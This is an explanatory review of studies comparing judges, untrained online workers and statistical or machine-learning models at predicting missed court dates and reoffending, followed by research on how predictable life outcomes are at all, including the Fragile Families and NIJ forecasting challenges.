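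The researchers also worked out how wrong the guess would have to be to wipe out the gain. Suppose the most lenient judges release 80% of the people at some level of risk. The records show how that 80% behaved, but nobody knows how the other 20% would have behaved if released. The researchers made increasingly pessimistic assumptions about people like these, whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed.

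| Assumed risk of the people whom even lenient judges would jail | Fewer missed dates, same number jailed | Fewer people jailed, same number of missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| As the model predicts | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 times as high | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| Twice as high | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Three times as high | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Certain to miss court | 14.4% | 18.5% |

Some gain remains even in the worst case, where every one of these people would have missed court. Its size is unclear because the working paper's figures for that case are inconsistent. Next to the 14.4% and 18.5% reductions, the paper lists a missed-date rate of 10.5% and a jailing rate of 23.4%. Compared with the judges' actual rates of 11.3% and 26.4%, those are reductions of only about 7.5% and 11%. The less extreme cases don't have a discrepancy of this size. It seems reasonable to trust the estimate of 18% to 25% fewer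 missed dates if judges' hidden information is moderately useful, and to expect considerably less if it is nearly perfect.

The model also did at least as well when the researchers trained it on cases up to 2012 and tested it on the first months of 2013. They then repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban US counties. Most of those counties ask judges to consider public safety, so the model predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be rearrested. Judges released just over half of the riskiest 1%, and 76.6% of those they released missed court or were rearrested. Ranking all defendants by risk would have cut these failures by 18.8% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by 24.5% with the same number of failures.

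The national result shows that New York's judges were not unusually bad, but it is weaker evidence than the New York study. The national data did not identify individual judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones. The estimate depends entirely on guessing how the people in jail would have behaved if released.

All these simulations assume that judges would always follow the model's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only an experiment could show what judges would do with it.

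### Goals that the model ignores

A model trained to predict missed court dates might predict them better than judges do and still make worse decisions, because judges may also care about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias.

New York judges might have been trying to prevent violence, even though the law didn't require it. But ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have cut rearrests for violent crime by 15.0%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. People who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be rearrested.

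A court that cared mostly about violence would do better to train the model on violent crime. A model that predicted murder, rape and robbery would have cut rearrests for those crimes by 57.3%, from about 1.4% of defendants to 0.6%, but it would have cut missed court dates by only 3.4%. Both models improved on the judges by every measure the researchers checked, so the judges' decisions can't be explained as a sensible compromise between these goals.

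A risk model could also worsen racial disparities, even without data on race, because a criminal record can be correlated with race. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of defendants and 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed. Under the model's ranking they would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, with the Black share rising from 57.3% to 59.8% and the Hispanic share falling slightly. The 2018 abstract says that the gains can come with smaller racial disparities, but that requires an extra rule. If the court ranked defendants separately within each racial group and jailed each group in proportion to its share of all defendants, missed dates would still fall by 23.0%, less than two percentage points short of the reduction without the rule.

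Judges may also take pity on defendants who have jobs or children, and the New York records had no information on either. Kleinberg and colleagues responded by citing a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which researchers gave statistical bail guidelines to eight of sixteen judges, chosen at random, and followed 1,920 of the judges' cases. The decisions of judges who received the guidelines matched them much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing risk against family circumstances as they wished would have had no reason to change. This is weak evidence, since judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

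Two practical complications mattered little. A judge might release a dangerous defendant because the jail is full, but the results barely changed when the researchers made the model release the same share of defendants as the judges did in each borough and each three-month period. A judge might also set bail expecting it to keep a defendant in jail, only for the defendant to find the money. But among defendants released without having to pay, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time.

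Rambachan and Ludwig later used the same records to ask whether any combination of goals and private information could justify a judge's decisions, rather than testing possible goals one at a time. They compared people a judge released with people the same judge jailed. Suppose that 45% of the high-risk people a judge released missed court, and that at most 30% of the lower-risk people the judge jailed would have done so, going by how similar people behaved when more lenient judges released them. If the two groups are alike in everything the judge cares about for its own sake, such as race and age, the judge must have misjudged their risks. No degree of reluctance to jail people could justify both decisions, and neither could anything the judge noticed in court.

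Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of them failed. Those judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. Courthouse News reports the same figure from Rambachan's article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

This finding is much more modest than the simulation result, in which the model beat all 25 of the busiest judges. The two results are compatible because a judge who passes the newer test may still be a poor predictor whose decisions happen to fit some possible set of goals. The test assumes that the researchers have listed the characteristics that judges care about for their own sake. If a judge is lenient towards married defendants out of sympathy, and married defendants miss court more often, the judge could fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk. New York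 changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so neither study describes how its judges decide now.

### A model of the judges does better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also wanted to know what the judges were doing wrong. Using the same facts, but no data on who missed court, they trained a second model to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant. They called it the predicted judge. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it follows the judges' usual policy and leaves out anything the recorded facts can't explain.

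They then repeated the comparison of lenient and strict judges, jailing the people whom the predicted judge was most likely to jail. Raising the jailing rate by 6.6 percentage points in this way cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges. A rise of 4.7 points was enough to match the real judges' reduction. Depending on which fifth of judges was compared, the predicted judge achieved 43% to 52% of the risk model's saving in jail places, and a third to a half of its extra reduction in missed dates.

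The predicted judge imitated many judges at once, so it might have done better only because averaging cancels out individual mistakes, as it did for Goldberg's 29 clinicians. The researchers therefore built a separate model of each of the seven judges with the most cases, and each model also did better than the real judges.

Because a copy of a judge uses only the recorded facts, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges were misled by everything else, such as a defendant's manner or eye contact, and treated noise as useful information. Courtroom impressions are a plausible source of the noise, but the result doesn't identify them as the cause. A judge who is harsher when tired would also do worse than a steady copy, even if the defendant's manner had no influence. A particular unrecorded fact, such as a serious illness, may still be useful. The result shows only that, on average,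 the judges' departures from their own usual policy made their decisions worse.

The noise in judges' decisions was concentrated among the riskiest defendants. Judges nearly always released low-risk people. They were very likely to jail some high-risk defendants, but others were just as risky and judges usually released people with their profiles. Kleinberg and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because studies of schools had found that principals can identify their best and worst teachers but struggle to tell the ones in the middle apart. Making decisions more consistent fixes only part of the problem, because judges usually give too little weight to important facts such as the criminal record, and a model that copies them repeats that mistake.

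### How much machine learning added

Logistic regression, a much simpler method that statisticians had used for decades, also outperformed the judges on the New York records. It takes a weighted sum, like the formulas that Goldberg and Dawes studied, and converts it into a probability. The boosted trees' gains over the judges were about 25% larger. If the trees cut missed dates by 24.7%, logistic regression would have cut them by roughly 20%, so about four-fifths of the trees' improvement didn't need machine learning.

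The trees' advantage was greatest among the riskiest defendants. The table shows how often released defendants in each method's top risk group missed court.

| Group | People whom both methods put in the group | Missed court, boosted trees | Missed court, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 31% | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| Riskiest 5% | 60% | 45.3% | 41.1% |
| Riskiest 10% | 66% | 39.1% | 35.9% |
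| Riskiest 25% | 73% | 30.5% | 28.2% |

The choice between the two methods matters a lot if a court only wants to flag a few very risky people, but when it jails a quarter of defendants, as New York did, they mostly pick the same people and differ by about two percentage points.

This fits the claim that machines pass human experts on such tasks quickly and then improve slowly. A basic statistical model outperformed the judges, and a much more flexible one, trained on more than 400,000 cases, extended that lead by a quarter. That is still a real improvement, but both models used the same fifty or so facts, so comparing them is little guide to how much richer information could improve a model. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb in machine learning that more data improves predictions more than a better algorithm does, but comparing two methods on one set of records can't test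 it.

Nobody asked people without legal training to decide the cases in the study, so it isn't clear whether years on the bench had made the judges any better at predicting who would miss court.

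## 2018 to 2020: untrained crowds against tools that predict reoffending

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked people without legal training to predict reoffending. They recruited 400 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge, the seriousness of that charge, and the numbers of adult offences, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. After each answer, the worker learned whether it was right. Everyone earned a dollar, and those who got more than 65% right earned five dollars more.

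Twenty workers judged each of the 1,000 defendants, so Dressel and Farid could score both the individual workers and the majority vote of each group of twenty.

COMPAS had already rated the same defendants. Courts had used it on more than a million offenders since its creation in 1998, according to Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how it works. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, such as whether their parents have ever gone to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software then gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

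| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 52% |
| Average worker | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Majority vote of twenty workers | 67.0% |

The crowd's lead over COMPAS was small enough to be chance. COMPAS's lead over single workers was also small but statistically significant, which most headlines about the study left out. Despite their similar scores, the crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. For nearly a third, being classed as a likely reoffender depended on whether the crowd or the software made the prediction.

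Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and reported that individual workers' scores ranged from 38% to 80%. Bansak takes this spread as a warning against relying on any one person, but much of it is probably luck. If 400 people each had a 62% chance of judging any defendant correctly, and each judged 50 defendants, the best would score about 82% and the worst about 42%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that some workers were gifted at the task.

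### Two facts against 137 questions

Dressel and Farid also built a logistic regression that used the same seven facts as the workers. It was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS on the same test cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A second model, which used only age and the number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid said that someone young with many convictions is high-risk, and called this "kind of obvious."

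Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objected to the comparison. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score uses only six inputs, and most of the 137 items concern help a defendant might need, such as treatment. If so, the contrast is between two inputs and six, rather than 137. But two inputs still did as well as six, and courts pay for the tool that uses six.

The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested the two-input model on the same data used to build it, which would overstate its accuracy. That is a serious problem when a model has many inputs and few cases, but this one had two inputs and thousands of cases, far more than Dawes's rule of thumb required. Other researchers later fitted a similar model to 6,214 Broward defendants, tested it on the 1,000 whom the workers had judged, and found it 68% accurate.

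Like the five-score formula that beat Goldberg's clinicians, the two-input model got most of the available accuracy from a few well-chosen facts. Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?* reports that Dressel and Farid's more complex models did no better than the simple ones, though this doesn't settle whether any model could do much better.

### Why the result seemed to contradict the bail study

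Dressel and Farid's results surprised many researchers. The psychologist John Monahan told Scientific American, in *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that scores of studies since Meehl's book had found statistical prediction better than unguided judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues had just published another, very large study in which even logistic regression outperformed New York's judges. If models beat judges, and untrained people online match a model that courts pay for, it seems to follow that those people would beat the judges too. Dressel and Farid thought their results cast doubt on "the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction."

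But the two studies differed in almost every respect that affects such a comparison.

| | Bail study | Dressel and Farid |
|---|---|---|
| People | Judges | Online workers, alone and in groups of twenty |
| Machine | Model built from the city's own records | Commercial tool, then simple models |
| Outcome | Missed court date | New arrest within two years |
| Base rate | 15% of released defendants | 48% |
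| What the people knew | Case file, lawyers' arguments, the defendant in person | Seven listed facts |
| Feedback | Seldom or never | After every answer |
| Measure | Missed dates for a given number of people jailed | Share of yes-or-no answers that were right |

The most detailed complaint about these differences came from eight researchers and officials in the risk assessment field, several of whom worked for the federal courts. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues wrote that the design had "loaded the deck" for the workers in two ways. Nearly all the facts in the descriptions were known to predict reoffending, so the workers didn't have to separate the useful facts from the rest. A judge has to do this alone, with a file that may also cover the defendant's family, health, finances and military service. The workers were also trained as they went, since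 they learned the answer after each case. Holsinger and colleagues would have preferred to test the workers again on new cases without feedback.

Their other complaints are weaker. They doubted that the workers were untrained, because the advertisement was titled "Predicting Crime" and may have attracted people who knew the subject. They also suggested that workers might have searched the internet for risk factors to earn the bonus. Dressel and Farid did not ask about the workers' backgrounds, so neither possibility can be ruled out. But workers who knew the subject or searched online would mostly have learned to look at age and past convictions, which the descriptions already included.

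Holsinger and colleagues didn't run an experiment, so they could not say how much the feedback or the choice of facts had helped.

### What a share of votes is worth as a probability

Bansak kept the same experiment but changed the measures of performance. Courts mostly use risk tools to estimate risk rather than to get a yes-or-no prediction. A judge might release people below one level of risk, supervise those in the middle and jail only those above a higher level, and the right levels depend on the consequences of each choice. These decisions require calibrated estimates.

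He took the share of the twenty workers who answered yes as the crowd's probability for each defendant, and compared it with two models that used the same seven facts, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees. The crowd's probabilities were poorly calibrated and often close to 0% or 100%, while the models seldom gave such extreme estimates. The crowd's Brier score of 0.240 was clearly worse than either model's and barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The crowd still ranked defendants reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.709.

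These two results are consistent because the share of workers who answer yes measures their agreement, not the probability of reoffending. Suppose all twenty workers correctly think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending. Each has to answer yes or no, so all twenty answer yes, and the share is 100%. Predicting 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for predicting 60%. So some of the crowd's overconfidence came from the way Dressel and Farid collected the answers. Bansak acknowledges that they never presented the shares as probabilities.

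His evidence against the crowd is less clear on the original measures, accuracy and AUC. He estimated in two ways how much the models' results would vary by chance. When he tested the models on a fresh random sample of 1,000 defendants each time, the crowd's results fell within the models' range, but when he always used the 1,000 defendants whom the workers had judged, the crowd fell below it. The reanalysis therefore shows that models give much better probabilities than a count of votes, and perhaps slightly better rankings.

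Both the crowd and Bansak's models were unfair in one respect. They wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. A second wave of workers also saw each defendant's race, but their errors followed the same pattern and the crowd's accuracy hardly changed (66.5% instead of 67.0%). Holsinger and colleagues point out that these unequal errors follow mathematically when a predictor is equally reliable for two groups with different arrest rates. The arrest rates may be misleading, since the number of arrests for minor crimes depends partly on where the police patrol.

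### Turning the feedback on and off

Lin and colleagues tested the disputed features of the design by changing them. They recruited 645 people through the same website, and each judged 50 cases. Participants answered on a 30-point probability scale with no 50% option, so every answer also counted as a yes or a no. For each set of cases, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to learn the outcome after every answer or to get no feedback.

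There were four sets of cases. The first was Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, 48% of whom had a new arrest of any kind within two years. The second used the same defendants but counted only an arrest for a violent crime, and 11% had one. The other two came from places that used the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an older tool that the developers of COMPAS took as their starting point. One covered 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state, 29% of whom had a new arrest. The other covered 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, 9% of whom were incarcerated again.

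The original result held up when the researchers repeated the original conditions. It did not hold up for violent crime.

| Outcome | Base rate | COMPAS | Lin and colleagues' model | People with feedback | People without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 65% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

The model in the table is a logistic regression that used the same facts as the participants. The figures for people with feedback cover only their last ten answers, after they had time to learn. In both LSI-R sets, people also did worse than the tool and the model, especially without feedback.

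For violent crime, feedback cut the accuracy gap between people and COMPAS from 29 percentage points to 6. The researchers assigned feedback at random, so it must have caused the improvement. For any new arrest, it cut the gap only from 3 points to 1. People without feedback were wrong about 40% of the defendants in the violent-crime set. Only 11% of the defendants committed a violent crime, so even if participants missed every one of them, they also wrongly predicted violence for at least 29% of all defendants. They did this although the screen told them the base rate. Feedback seems to have taught them that "no" was usually the right answer, which would help little with predicting any new arrest, since half of those defendants reoffended.

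Participants who had learned this lesson still did worse than the rule of always answering "no", which matches COMPAS's 89% accuracy. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), a study of the Broward data for the news organization ProPublica, found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to reoffend violently went on to do so. This is compatible with the 89%, which also counts the many people COMPAS correctly rated as unlikely to be violent.

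It isn't clear whether feedback also made people better at ranking defendants by risk. Participants who received it kept lowering their estimates, so a 40% at the start did not mean the same as a 40% at the end, and Lin and colleagues left them out of the ranking comparison. A court could teach its judges the base rate in an afternoon, though they might not use it. To rank defendants better, judges would have to learn which facts matter and by how much. Even the improvement in base-rate estimates may be hard to reproduce through feedback in court, because the participants got fifty outcomes within minutes and a judge might wait two years for one.

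The effect of base rates is harder to isolate than that of feedback because the researchers could not assign base rates at random. Each one came with a different outcome, place or population. People may misjudge violent crime for reasons other than its rarity. But participants overestimated risk in all three sets with lower base rates, including the two from other states, so rarity is a reasonable explanation.

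### More facts helped the models and not the people

In the two LSI-R sets, Lin and colleagues also varied how much they told participants about each person. They describe the two versions as giving five and fifteen risk factors, but their account of the methods lists fewer. The short version gave age, sex and the number of past arrests. The long version gave age, sex and a sentence on each of the tool's ten factors, which include criminal history, friends, work and drug use. One sentence said that the person had a drinking problem serious enough to interfere with work.

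With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked the cases about as well as a model that had the same facts. The long descriptions improved the model's rankings but hardly changed people's. Suppose a probation office can supervise only half of the people on its books and wants to pick the riskiest. The table shows the share of eventual reoffenders it would supervise if people, the tool or the model ranked the cases from the long descriptions.

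| Ranked by | Probationers (base rate 9%) | People under supervision (base rate 29%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| Participants without feedback | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 80% | 66% |

Roughly 176 of the 1,954 probationers returned to custody. The half that participants rated riskiest would have contained about 102 of them, compared with 88 for a random half, 130 for the LSI-R and 141 for the model. The model had an advantage over the LSI-R because Lin and colleagues fitted it to cases from the same population. The results for the smaller group point the same way but are less reliable. That group contained only about 90 reoffenders, so the riskiest halves chosen by the participants and the LSI-R differed by about five reoffenders.

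Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, had expected the additional facts to distract people. Instead, people did about as well as before and the model pulled ahead. Machines had almost no lead in ranking on the short descriptions, and they gained one by combining more facts than people managed to use. A machine that stayed at the human level because it had only three facts would therefore look as if it had reached a plateau.

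All the additional facts came from a risk assessment tool, so they were relevant to reoffending. Lin and colleagues hoped that later studies would include irrelevant and distracting information.

### What online workers cannot show about judges

Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Farid told Scientific American that judges, prosecutors, parole boards and probation officers learn a lot about people over the years and use it in their decisions. He thought fifty rounds of feedback gave the workers at most a rough substitute for that experience.

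Experience teaches some things. A probation officer who supervises someone for two years sees whether that person is arrested again, but bail judges seldom get even that much feedback. Farid's point is stronger as a reason to test judges than as evidence of how well they would do.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that online workers do not represent experts and that they only predict, while experts have to decide. A worker who wrongly answers "no" loses part of a bonus, but a judge who wrongly releases someone may see the case in the newspapers and might become more cautious as a result, even if the judge estimates risk as well as the worker does. The paper still treats the workers' accuracy as a possible benchmark for experts.

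That benchmark could be too high or too low, since judges see much more information than the workers did and some of it may mislead them. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. Those studies used different cases, so their results can't be combined with the workers' scores to show whether professionals predict better than untrained people, or by how much.

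The experiments are more informative about untrained people than about experts. A model with two inputs outperformed the average untrained person by about five percentage points and matched the majority vote of twenty such people. To measure how well experts predict, researchers would have to give the same written descriptions to experienced judges or probation officers, which neither Dressel and Farid nor Lin and colleagues did.

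## 2020 to 2026: how much of these outcomes can be predicted at all

Very different predictors have reached almost the same score on these tasks. Boosted trees trained on hundreds of thousands of New York bail cases had an AUC of 0.707. In the Broward County experiment, which had different defendants and a different outcome, the votes of twenty untrained workers had an AUC of 0.709. If the predictability ceiling (the best accuracy possible with the available information) is low, a predictor with a score that looks mediocre can still be close to it.

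### How a perfect forecaster can look mediocre

Suppose 1,000 defendants fall into two equal groups. Based on everything in their files, people in one group have a 20% chance of reoffending and people in the other have a 40% chance. About 100 people from the low-risk group and 200 from the high-risk group will reoffend, so the base rate is 30%.

A forecaster who knows these risks has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the low-risk group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the high-risk group, or 0.20 overall. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and predicts 30% for everyone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Knowing the risks improves the score by only 0.01.

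The forecaster's AUC is also low, at 0.62. Pairing each of the 300 reoffenders with each of the 700 others gives 210,000 pairs, of which the forecaster ranks 80,000 correctly, ties 100,000 and ranks 30,000 incorrectly. The forecaster's accuracy is 70%, the same as predicting that no one will reoffend. The forecasts are still useful, because the half the forecaster rates riskier contains 200 of the 300 reoffenders, compared with an average of 150 in a random half.

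Everyone who does better than the base rate in this example has an expected score between 0.20 and 0.21, so a slight improvement could take a machine past all of them. Scores can also be much worse than the base rate's. Someone who ranks the defendants perfectly but doubles their risks, to 40% and 80%, has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also overestimated risk, so people's scores may vary widely among the poorly calibrated and very little among the rest.

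The ceiling on accuracy depends on what is in the files. Suppose half of the high-risk group have steady jobs and a 20% risk, while the other half have no job and a 60% risk. A forecaster who can't see who has a job is right to say 40% for all of them. A forecaster who can see it has a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUC of 0.68, so one more fact about the same defendants has raised the ceiling.

### Chance, missing information and weak methods

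If accuracy stops rising, there are three possible reasons. The rest of the outcome may be chance, the predictors may lack information that matters, or their methods may make poor use of what they have. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts that help to separate these reasons:

*E*[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = *E*[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + *E*[(*f*(*X*) − *E*[*Y* | *X*])²]

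*X* stands for the recorded facts about a person, *Y* for the outcome, *f*(*X*) for the prediction and *E* for an average over people. The left-hand side is the average squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score. Var(*Y* | *X*) is how much outcomes vary among people with the same recorded facts. Lundberg and colleagues call its average the irreducible error, because no method can remove it without new facts. The other term is the learning error, which measures how far the predictions are from the average outcome of people with the same recorded facts.

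"Irreducible error" is a slightly misleading name, because the error comes from missing information as well as chance. In the example above, it fell from 0.20 to 0.18 once the forecaster knew who had a job. Learning error comes from weak methods and from having too few cases to learn from.

If weak methods limit prediction, better methods should predict more accurately from the same data. If missing information limits it, adding facts should improve a good method's predictions. Researchers can't test for chance directly. They can only infer it when neither better methods nor more facts help, and a new kind of fact could always overturn that inference.

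### What better methods add

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest test of methods for predicting life outcomes. The challenge used a study that had followed families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. Participants had to predict those outcomes for the other half.

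The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (a survey measure of perseverance), whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. There were 457 applicants, and 160 teams made valid submissions. All the teams used the same data, and the organisers scored the predictions on cases the teams had not seen. A poor result would therefore be hard to blame on one researcher's choices.

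Salganik and colleagues report the scores as R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with predicting the average for everyone, so 0 is no better than the average and 1 is perfect. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a benchmark that used four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome, or a similar measure, at age 9. The benchmark beat many of the submissions.

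The scores alone don't show whether the teams were close to the best possible score, because the perfect forecaster in the example above would also have an R² of only 0.05. The same R² can also mean different things for different outcomes. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the challenge, 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had a caregiver who had lost a job. Predicting 6% for everyone gives a Brier score of about 0.056 for eviction, so an R² of 0.05 would lower it by only about 0.003.

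The similarity of the submissions is better evidence. The teams used many different techniques, but for every outcome even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining the submissions hardly improved the predictions. Nearly all the teams did well on the same children and badly on the same few, who tended to have unusually high or low grades.

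This surprised Salganik, who told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that before the project he must have thought machine learning was "somehow magic." He now doubts that any approach would do much better with the same data. When he asks audiences to guess the results, data scientists tend to expect more accurate predictions than social scientists do, and policymakers often have very high expectations.

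But agreement between teams can't rule out learning error that they all shared. They had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, so every method might have missed the same real patterns. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

A 2021 competition on reoffending had many more cases. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, asked teams to predict new arrests among people on parole in Georgia during each of their first three years after release. The teams had data on about 18,000 people to learn from, and the agency scored their predictions for another 7,807. Predictions for the second and third years covered only people with no earlier arrest on parole. The table compares the best scores with a baseline that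 gives everyone the average rate for their sex.

| Parolees | New arrest | Baseline Brier score | Winning Brier score | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 31% | 0.215 | 0.190 | 11% |
| Men, year 2 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.154 | 18% |
| Men, year 3 | 21% | 0.164 | 0.146 | 11% |
| Women, year 1 | 22% | 0.171 | 0.154 | 10% |
| Women, year 2 | 18% | 0.146 | 0.120 | 18% |
| Women, year 3 | 15% | 0.128 | 0.114 | 11% |

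Most of the baselines come from *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022). The 0.171 for women in the first year is derived from the arrest rates, because the paper's table gives the average of the men's and women's scores where the women's score would go. Adding race and age to the men's first-year baseline lowered it only from 0.215 to 0.210, so the winners gained something from the other information in the file.

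The agency called the winning forecasts "substantially better" than chance and the demographic baselines, but the winners differed little from each other. For men in the first year, the fourth-placed small team scored 0.192, and its gap to the overall winner was less than a tenth of the winner's lead over the baseline. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (2025), by White, Rief and colleagues, compared the winners' methods, which included decision trees, neural networks and regressions, and concluded that the simpler models did practically as well as the complex ones. It also cites a 2017 comparison by Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim, in which newer algorithms predicted reoffending better than older ones, but the best and worst performed similarly in all ten scenarios.

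*Model Performance*, an informal analysis on a personal project page, supports the same conclusion. Boosted trees fitted to the Georgia data had an AUC of about 0.70 in each of the three years, and their Brier scores were only 0.001 to 0.006 better than logistic regression's.

Comparing this 0.70 with New York's 0.707 can't show whether risk tools have improved over the decades, because AUC depends on how much the people being ranked differ in risk. The same tool will have a higher AUC among a mixture of first-time defendants and repeat offenders than among repeat offenders alone. To measure progress, researchers have to run old and new tools on the same people. The comparisons that do this, such as Duwe and Kim's and the one between trees and logistic regression in New York, show small gains from newer methods.

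### What more facts add

If methods account for so little of the error, missing information might explain more of it. Lundberg and colleagues looked for such information by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades.

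Some of the surprises came from events after age 9, when the data ended. Bella (a pseudonym) had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her schoolwork suffered. Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4, got 1.75 in a term when he took his online classes in the basement and often played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he went back to getting As.

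Other important facts were available at the time, but the survey had missed them or recorded them crudely. Lola's average was higher than predicted (3.75 instead of 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey's was lower than predicted (1.25 instead of 2.71). She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

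These stories are plausible, but they are explanations after the fact. Other children lose a parent and keep up their grades, and we can't tell from the interviews how much any of these facts would have improved predictions across thousands of families. The interviewers also did not find a short list of missing questions that would have helped with most children, because a different detail seemed to matter in each family. Such details are hard to use, since a model needs many cases to learn what a rare detail means. Lundberg and colleagues point out that "more data" can therefore mean two things. Data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error, while more facts about each person reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error.

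They expect prediction to be easier when the gap between the facts and the outcome is very short, or when an earlier version of the outcome predicts the later one. Bail partly fits both descriptions, since a missed court date usually comes within months rather than years and the file lists earlier missed dates. The low scores for predicting teenagers' lives may therefore understate how well bail outcomes can be predicted.

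The Georgia competition is an imperfect test of whether adding facts improves prediction. From the second year, teams could also use information about each person's time on parole, such as drug tests and the share of days in work. The share of error that the winners removed rose from about 11% to 18%. But the agency had averaged the parole figures over all three years. If someone went to jail in the second year and could not work, their employment figure would partly reflect the arrest that the teams were trying to predict.

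IdleSpeculation, one of the two leading teams in the second year, had tried to recover the numbers behind the averages, including the length of time used to calculate a person's jobs per year. That length could have helped its model identify people who had left supervision early, though it is a guess that this explains the team's lead. White and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have leaked information about the outcome. In the third year, with the same facts available, the gain fell back to 11%. The competition therefore provides weak evidence that richer records would help.

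Language models may be able to use information that tables of variables leave out. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. The result held up, with more variation, among the 1,618 people with complete data. This is good evidence that ordinary writing contains predictive information. But cognitive ability and education are favourable cases, because an essay is a sample of its writer's ability. Police reports and probation officers' notes are not samples of a future crime, so reoffending needs its own test, which would compare a model that reads the case file with one that uses only the usual variables, on the same people.

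Governments and companies also hold records on far more people than any survey can follow. Lundberg and colleagues think these records could reduce learning error but warn that the information in them may be less useful for prediction than survey answers.

### Whether the data were too poor to show the limit

Both competitions may have measured the limits of their data rather than the limits of prediction. In Georgia, the agency had protected people's identities by replacing their locations with areas of at least 100,000 residents and making other variables less precise. The data on gang membership, one of the most useful predictors, left out women. Seven of the winning teams added outside data, mostly from the census, but gained little, perhaps because they could link it to parolees only through these large areas. The Fragile Families Challenge data had similar limits, since the organisers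 removed genetic and geographic information for privacy, and families reported all the outcomes themselves.

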